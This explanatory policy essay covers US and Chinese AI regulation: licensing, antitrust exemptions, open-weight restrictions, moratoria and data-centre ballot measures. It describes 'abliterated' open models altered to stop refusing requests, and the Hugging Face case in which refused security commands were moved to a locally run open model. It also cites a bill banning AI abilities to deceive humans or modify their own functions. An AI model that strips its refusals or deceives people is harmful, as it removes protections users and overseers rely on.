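Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law and leave stronger state laws in place.

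### Constitutional limits

A president probably cannot create a compulsory licence alone. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. Congress would therefore have to pass a bill like MONITOR or Gottheimer's.

Such a law could still raise free-speech problems. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its trained parameters. They describe approval as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts are more likely to allow than an outright ban on publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a court. An AI licensing law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it included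 the same protections and published its criteria.

Developers could also claim that a refusal denied them due process. Mark and Scher see little risk of this but advise regulators to state what right a company has to develop a model and when that right begins.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

The largest AI companies may also want to coordinate with one another. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint slowdown might break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, because courts could treat it as an agreement to restrict output.

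Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, a combination he thinks would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company didn't need a waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

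Whether companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that companies may generally share technical information about cyber threats. By the same reasoning, warning a competitor about a new way to steal models would probably be legal, and it would protect customers and reduce catastrophic risk. But the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Such an agreement could allow more time for safety work but could also keep prices high and delay better products.

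Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption limited to sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and data theft by Chinese companies. Their proposal became part of the still-pending annual defence bill in September, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government, through CAISI, could also require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them. Because each company would be obeying a public rule, competitors would not need a private agreement.

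### Designs that avoid the conflict

Lawmakers can remove much of the conflict by changing who pays. In the earlier example, reviewing one model from the $20 billion company and one from the $100 million company costs $40 million in total. If the regulator did all the work, a levy of 0.2% on both companies' revenue would cover that cost, and the smaller company would pay $200,000 instead of $20 million. In practice, each company would still have to pay for its own security.

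A regulator could also approve routine repairs in advance, so that a developer could fix a biased or harmful model without waiting for a new review. It could write the standards itself, after hearing from small developers, users and workers as well as the largest companies.

Jayapal's framework deals with concentration more directly. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and their boards would include union and public-interest representatives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). These conditions would give workers and users some power even if few companies remained. But the framework doesn't exempt small companies, which would all need a charter from a new authority. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, which would favour those with the best lobbyists.

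## Restrictions on open-weight models

A government that approves a closed model too hastily can usually order the developer to withdraw it. Such an order would not work for an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded its weights, the numerical parameters set by training, can keep running it. Some people therefore want governments to restrict the release of weights. Opponents say that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of AI and make models harder for outsiders to check.

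### What release allows and what it removes

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately. A hospital could use one to summarise patients' notes without sending them to an AI company. A bias researcher can test the model on a million job applications without risking a suspended account, examine its internals for the source of a bias, and publish results that others can reproduce on the same version.

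Small companies and public bodies can also build on a model they could not afford to train. In June 2026, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the president of the software company Replit, who welcomes the pressure Chinese open models could put on prices.

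Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer see who is using the model, withdraw it, or keep its safeguards in place. A security executive told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, altered to stop refusing requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that word. The loss of control also matters for present harms. A developer that finds its chatbot encouraging self-harm can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

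Experiments in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that some safeguards, such as filtering training data, may survive a model's release, but filtering does not stop a user from supplying dangerous information in a prompt.

### How Hugging Face used an open model after the break-in

Hugging Face's investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events from the July 2026 break-in. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through the developers' commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the real attack commands they had to submit. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

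The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Within hours, the team finished work that it says would usually have taken days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2, which had been public for only about a month. The ban on Chinese open models that the Trump administration was reportedly considering later in July would have ruled it out. But a closed model could have done the same work if its developer had vetted the team in advance, so the case supports access for defenders more than open weights as such. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed ones.

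### Marginal risk, step by step

People can misuse almost any model, so evidence of misuse does not show what a restriction would prevent. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what people could already do without them.

In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

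| Step | Question | The DeepSeek attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers use the model to help them attack organisations |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | A lot; attackers have ordinary hacking tools and can sometimes misuse closed models |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the damage? | Software patches, network monitoring and the police |
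| 4. Marginal risk | How much does the open model add? | Unknown; the count of countries shows that hackers used it, not which attacks would otherwise have failed |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defenders cope with the addition? | Partly; they can run the same model, but many organisations are slow to patch |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That hackers could not easily switch to another model, and that later open models are no better at hacking |

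An experiment could supply the missing estimate of how many break-ins an open model adds. Suppose skilled testers break into 20 of 200 practice networks with ordinary tools, 28 with closed models and 36 with an open model. The open model adds 8 break-ins if attackers could otherwise use a closed one, and 16 if they could not. If defenders using open models would stop 6 of the 36, the increase falls to 2 or 10.

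In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for sexual deepfakes. The first judgement needs revisiting because models are now far better at hacking.

The method is also weak when developers release models in quick succession. Each model may add little risk compared with the one before, so all of them pass, even though the last is much more dangerous than the first. Regulators can correct for this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

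### How far open models trail closed ones

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. In July it found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports both estimates and adds that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, topped a major coding leaderboard in July. But the gap varies by capability. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites an American and British government analysis that rated top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities.

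Closed developers cannot keep a dangerous capability to themselves for long. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so with a lag of six to eight months, an open model of similar overall ability would arrive between October and December, though one with similar hacking skills may take longer. Open models can add a lot of risk even when they trail closed ones, because the more advanced closed models are not available to everyone.

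Whether a few months are useful depends on the danger. Software companies with early access to the closed model can fix many flaws in that time, such as those in a browser. But six months might not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in the company's position on open weights that defending people against a pandemic virus would take years even in the best case.

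A restriction on American developers alone may gain no time. If the best Chinese open model is at least as good at hacking as the best American one, attackers can use the Chinese model instead.

### Deepfakes, bias tests and access

Open image generators show how releasing model weights can increase present harms. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for generating images of identifiable people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times. Making a new one takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a home computer.

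Closed systems can also produce sexualised images of real women, as xAI's chatbot Grok did on a large scale in January 2026. xAI limited the function after a public outcry. The developer of an open-weight image generator cannot do the same to copies that people run on their own computers.

Restricting open language models could increase other present harms. Bias researchers would depend more on developers' permission, and hospitals or charities that wanted privacy would have fewer models to choose from. An article in Just Security notes that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to afford to train a leading model, and that they adapt open ones to local languages and laws.

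A rule against distributing image models built to make sexual images of real people is independent, because it addresses a present harm without affecting catastrophic risk. The computing thresholds in the American frontier laws would not cover these models. A broad restriction on capable language models could create a conflict of effect by making discrimination harder to detect. Lawmakers can reduce that conflict by restricting only models that fail a test for a specific danger.

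### Five restrictions and their limits

| Restriction | Copies already downloaded | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on release or use | Law-abiding users may stop; criminals can continue | Loses them some customers, but does not stop releases abroad |
| Capability threshold | No effect | Works only where a government can enforce it against them |
| Delayed release | No effect on earlier models | Little effect unless they also wait |
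| Export controls | No effect | Control of chips may slow them; control of American weights does not stop them publishing their own |
| Duties on hosting sites | Makes copies harder to find | Covers their models on sites within the law's reach |

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American research through "distillation" (training one model on another's outputs). Officials also considered stopping American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei objects that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning cyberattacks or biological attacks. Such a ban would raise costs for startups and do little about misuse.

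A ban might make more sense as a way to avoid dependence on China. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's free models to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms and warns that China gives the weights away to sell everything used with them. But this argument is about economic and strategic power, and it applies equally to a harmless model.

Computing power is a poor threshold for restricting open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of October 20, no released Chinese model was estimated to exceed 10^26 training operations, and the largest used about 2 × 10^25. California's SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26, would therefore cover none of them, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover the largest.

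Testing for particular dangers is more precise. Amodei wants to require that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Testers would first need to remove an open model's safeguards, because users can remove them too. An article in Tech Policy Press likewise argues that publishing a model's weights should not excuse its developer from reducing foreseeable risks. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part.

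Delaying the release of a model's weights helps if someone uses the time to prepare. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. A fixed waiting period without such work would only postpone attacks. It would also postpone outside bias tests, unless researchers got access during the wait.

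**Export controls.** *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule from the Biden administration covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published ones. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

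The order could work because Anthropic ran the models itself. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, and advertised it as free from borders. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one candidate because they are physical objects that officials can stop at a border, but controlling them also slows the training of harmless models.

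**Duties on hosting sites.** Governments could require websites that distribute models to remove those built for abuse, or to check who downloads the riskiest ones. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users had kept copies, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) reported that they had re-uploaded thousands elsewhere. A rule covering every large site would make such models harder for casual users to find, which could prevent much harassment, but it would hardly hinder a skilled attacker, who needs only one copy.

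### Whether weights are speech

US restrictions on publishing model weights could face a First Amendment challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

The nearest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption code. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with him in 1999, partly because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

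Weights are harder to defend as speech, because a training process sets them and nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. But researchers do study them, and publishing them conveys information that a written description could not. Even if weights count as speech, courts give the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

Chinese developers operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad. Someone who wanted to download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 for research could argue that this right covers model weights, though a company that wanted the model only to cut costs would have a weaker claim.

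### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The release of Kimi K3 prompted technology companies to defend open weights in a joint letter dated July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2.

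The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that reliance on a few providers creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In cybersecurity, Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders.

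Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Forlini notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies like Replit save money by building on those models. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, since its main models are closed. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position on the risks of open weights. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

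Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In his reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disputed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology. Besides mandatory testing, he wants the United States to keep powerful chips from China and stop industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since cheap open models compete with Claude.

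### Alliances across the ethics and safety divide

Organisations that agree on little else signed the July letter, including the nonprofits Mozilla and EleutherAI, the military contractor Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. EleutherAI's researchers also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so an organisation can defend open weights and still try to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of the models. CrowdStrike signed too, less than three months before it reported the attacks that used DeepSeek's model.

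Free-market advocates mostly oppose restrictions. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Amodei replied a week later that he did not want a ban. Mandatory tests could still burden a small developer, however.

People whose main concern is competition with China disagree. Some officials want to keep Chinese models out of American companies. Others fear that closing American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones, as the Just Security article argues. Amodei shares the first group's fear of an authoritarian state armed with AI, but he rejects that group's remedy because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and never publishes.

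AI ethics and AI safety each have supporters on both sides of the debate over restricting open-weight models. A researcher who tests for racial bias has reason to want open weights, while a campaigner against sexual deepfakes has reason to restrict some of them. Someone worried about engineered pandemics may want strict limits, while someone worried about loss of control may want outsiders to study a model's internal workings. People's positions depend more on the harm they have in mind, and on whether they trust companies or governments to control access, than on whether they identify with ethics or safety.

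### China's proposed controls

In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for China to encourage "open source and openness", but in the same speech he asked for security and control. Webster concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance these goals.

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk, a company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model passed 10^26 training operations, passed 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ministries would ban exports of some other technologies outright, including certain tools that generate malicious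 code to attack critical infrastructure.

China's proposed AI export controls would be fairly lenient on open releases. The plan exempts technology already in the public domain, and the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Exporters have had to register since October 16, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, still describes the controls themselves as a proposal.

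Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. If Beijing refuses licences for the most dangerous models, a matching American restriction could delay attackers by months. Otherwise, attackers could keep downloading the Chinese models.

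## Moratoria and bans

Licences, tests and limits on open weights set conditions for building or releasing AI. Moratoria and bans tell people to stop, either for a time or for good, but proposals differ in what has to stop:

| Measure | Trigger | When it ends | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Someone uses AI for a listed purpose, such as identifying faces in a crowd | When lawmakers repeal it or add exceptions | Purchase records, search logs, court files, complaints |
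| Ban on a capability | A system can do something forbidden, such as outperform people at most mental work | Often never | Tests during and after training |
| Pause in training | A planned model would exceed a limit, such as 10^25 operations | After a fixed time, or once safety rules exist | Records of computing use, inspections, whistleblowers |
| Halt to data-centre construction | A planned site would exceed a limit on power or water | After a fixed time, a new law or a public vote | Building permits, grid connections, site visits |

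People worried about present harms have mostly wanted to ban particular uses of AI, while people worried about catastrophic risk have mostly wanted to pause training and ban certain capabilities. Both groups have reasons to support limits on data centres.

### Facial recognition and the EU's prohibited practices

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Boston followed in 2020. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Supporters of the bans objected to mass surveillance and to the software's higher error rates for Black and Asian faces. San Francisco had to amend its ban within months because the wording also covered the face-unlock feature on city employees' phones.

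Some governments relaxed their bans within two years. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval, but a 2022 law allowed many uses. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but as violent crime rose, the council let police use it again in July 2022 to investigate serious offences.

Police have also got around the rules. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A year later it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network, apparently breaking the city's rules. A ban would be easier to enforce if it covered results obtained from others and required police to log every search.

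The EU AI Act's bans cover businesses as well as governments. Among other things, the act prohibits harmful social scoring, predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their profile alone, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It also bans reading people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may identify faces in public in real time only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, and normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

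According to National Law Review, this year's amendments added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material that apply from December 2, 2026. The bans are too new to show how well they work, but they will probably work better against companies that run image generators as a service than against open models.

Most of these bans leave catastrophic risk unchanged, because they restrict what people do with AI rather than how capable a model can become. The EU's ban on AI that manipulates people into significantly harmful decisions comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, since the EU's code of practice also treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

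### The 2023 pause letter and its critics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted the letter in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The quoted passage warns of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control.

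The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and her co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on March 31, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks and other ways to tell real from synthetic media, which they said their paper had proposed. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these ideas, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

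*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, calls for regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. It attributes the harm to the people and companies that deploy automated systems. A pause in training would do little about systems already in use. However, the statement does not show that a pause would make present harms worse, and a government could adopt its proposals during one.

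Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She was right, because the letter gave no measure of power that an inspector could check. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* objected that a pause would mainly hold back OpenAI while its competitors caught up. No leading laboratory adopted the six-month pause. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

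Scientists have paused research successfully before. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and researchers seem to have complied until the 1975 Asilomar meeting set conditions for resuming. But the biologists had a precise list of experiments, fairly few laboratories to persuade and little commercial money at stake.

### The superintelligence statement and bill

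In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with many others, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that they could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement did not specify who would decide when these conditions had been met.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. They cited the summer's break-ins by AI agents in the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban.

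Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of the definition is loose enough that a company and a regulator could disagree about whether it covers a system that beats most people at coding and mathematics but fails at simpler tasks.

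Any ban on a capability also has a timing problem, since officials cannot test a system until someone has built it. The bill tries to intervene earlier in two ways:

- It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Ordinary chatbots can already deceive people, so a broad reading would ban products now on sale.
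- It would pause development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The secretary who ran the department would adjust this threshold every year.

The pause addresses Mitchell's complaint about vagueness. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the bill's threshold is roughly the GPT-4 level used in the 2023 letter. But the pause has no time limit. A president who opposed the department could prolong the pause by leaving the department's jobs unfilled, while approving weak rules would let a president who opposed the pause end it early.

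Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors but said a "more measured approach" was necessary. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Democrats then won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause and a ban on "day 1". The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January. Lau and colleagues report a Democratic majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, they would fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, who opposes such controls.

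### What a training pause leaves in place

A training pause would not stop an employer from using a biased hiring tool built on a large model that is already on the market. Police could also keep using facial recognition, which runs on models far too small to reach the pause's threshold.

The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill might even delay fixing a biased system. According to The Standard, companies could not modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause. If the bias came from the underlying model, its developer might have to wait for the new department before retraining it. The pause would then reduce catastrophic risk while prolonging discrimination, which is a conflict of effect.

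A moratorium that blocks repairs to existing AI systems could still reduce other present harms, because it would also stop companies from deploying unreleased systems. That might keep a more manipulative chatbot away from teenagers, or give regulators time to deal with products they already know about. The net effect on present harm is therefore uncertain. Lawmakers could improve it by exempting repairs that tests show add no dangerous capabilities.

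A single law could combine a pause on training AI models with a ban on biased hiring tools or on police facial recognition, but the two parts would need different inspectors.

### Data centres on the November ballot

A limit on data centres could have broader support, because it affects electricity bills, air and water as well as the computing power available for AI. Sanders's moratorium bill of March 2026 tries to bring these interests together. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions:

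- Residents would need lower risks from pollution, no increase in their electricity bills, and the power to approve or reject a site.
- Workers would need protection from losing their jobs to AI, a share of the wealth it creates, and union jobs at the data centres.
- The government would have to check that AI products did not threaten civil rights, privacy or "the future of humanity" before companies released them.

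The bill covers sites used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or racks of equipment that use unusually large amounts of power. The Energy Department could inspect sites and demand documents, which makes this halt easier to check than a ban on a capability.

Local voters have acted faster than Congress. On November 3, 2026, 41 data-centre measures were on local ballots in 10 states, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Trackers' counts of the measures differ slightly, but all show that the industry lost nearly everywhere.

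Some of these measures only limited or paused construction, although some headlines described them all as bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that at least six places banned construction outright, and that one Kansas measure banned for 10 years any site using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. In Ohio, more than 82% of voters in Granville chose a complete ban. Sunbury, where Amazon had planned a $2 billion project, banned only sites above 25 megawatts, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Many communities in Maine paused construction for 180 days.

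Residents mostly had local reasons for supporting limits on data centres. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), a Florida organiser said that people he canvassed kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. Black-led groups in Memphis had already fought pollution from xAI's site. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought pollution from warehouses and trucks, nearly 80% of voters backed restrictions. "Stochastic Parrots" had also warned about the energy use of large models, so limits on data centres fit its concerns better than the 2023 letter did.

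The votes are weak evidence of support for slowing AI. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that 77% of about 266,000 voters across all the measures favoured restrictions, but the measures were mostly in places where opponents had already organised. The paper also counts at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium, a sizeable group but less than a tenth of the 535 members.

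A 25-megawatt limit would hardly slow the training of dangerous models. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly like Nvidia's widely used H100, a 25-megawatt site could run about 18,000 chips. Together they could complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American frontier laws, in a little over five months, and 10^25 in about 16 days. A developer could also build a larger site in the next county. Sunbury's limit can protect its residents, but it is an independent measure that leaves catastrophic risk largely unchanged.

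A national moratorium on new data centres would do more than a local one, because companies could not avoid it by moving to another county. Existing data centres would still keep running, however. A developer that used 30% of its chips for training and the rest to serve customers could double its training compute by switching another 30% to training. A national moratorium would therefore slow the growth of AI more than it would limit the next model. It could address both present harms and catastrophic risk, though the present harms it would reduce are mainly pollution and its effects on health, not discrimination or fraud.

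The alliance behind such a halt could break up over when to lift it. If Congress guaranteed cheap electricity and union jobs but left AI itself unregulated, many residents and workers might be satisfied, while people worried about superintelligence would have gained almost nothing except time. Sanders's bill guards against this by requiring that all the conditions be met before the halt ends. Construction unions might leave the alliance earlier, because their members lose work during a halt in return for better jobs later.

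Some local limits will be hard to reverse. In June 2026, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent data center ban that only another public vote can lift, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Statewide limits have been less successful. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium, according to MultiState, and a proposal in Ohio failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and owners of existing sites may be able to charge higher rents because they face less new competition, according to National Law Review.

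### Hidden training, foreign rivals and lost benefits

A large training run is difficult to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks or months, though critics doubt that a government could detect a secret one. A data centre that serves customers also uses a lot of power, so inspectors would need its computing records as well as its electricity bills. Fine-tuning is much harder to detect. The 25-megawatt site in the earlier example could finish a fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations in under half an hour. A pause on training new models is therefore easier to enforce than one that also forbids every modification.

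Foreign competition is a harder problem. Leading Chinese open models are only months behind American ones, so a one-year pause in the United States alone could give China the lead. Chinese developers might slow down without new American models to learn from, but nobody knows by how much. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they could support slowing down if others did too.

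The superintelligence bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. Sanders's data-centre bill would add pressure by banning exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. This would sharply change policy, since Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped. Chip controls could slow AI development in other countries while diplomats negotiated, but they would not stop a government that already had enough chips.

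A pause could also delay useful technology. After Ansari called for one, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Casar answers such objections by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Smaller medical models could continue, but a pause would still cause deaths if the best treatments depended on larger ones.

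Suppose a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved 100,000 people. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 80,000. Many people in AI safety think a pause would lower that chance by far more. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is practically impossible, or that a pause would only let a less careful country develop the technology first, would see no benefit to offset the 100,000 deaths.

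## Competition for staff, budgets and legislative time

Compatible measures can still compete for resources, and critics in AI ethics complain that work on catastrophic risk takes them away from people whom AI is harming now. The complaint could be about any of four resources:

- Public attention is the news coverage and concern that push politicians to act.
- Agency staff and money determine how many rules officials can enforce.
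- Legislative time covers drafting, hearings and floor votes.
- Bargaining concessions are what a bill's sponsors give up to win votes, such as a promise to override state laws.

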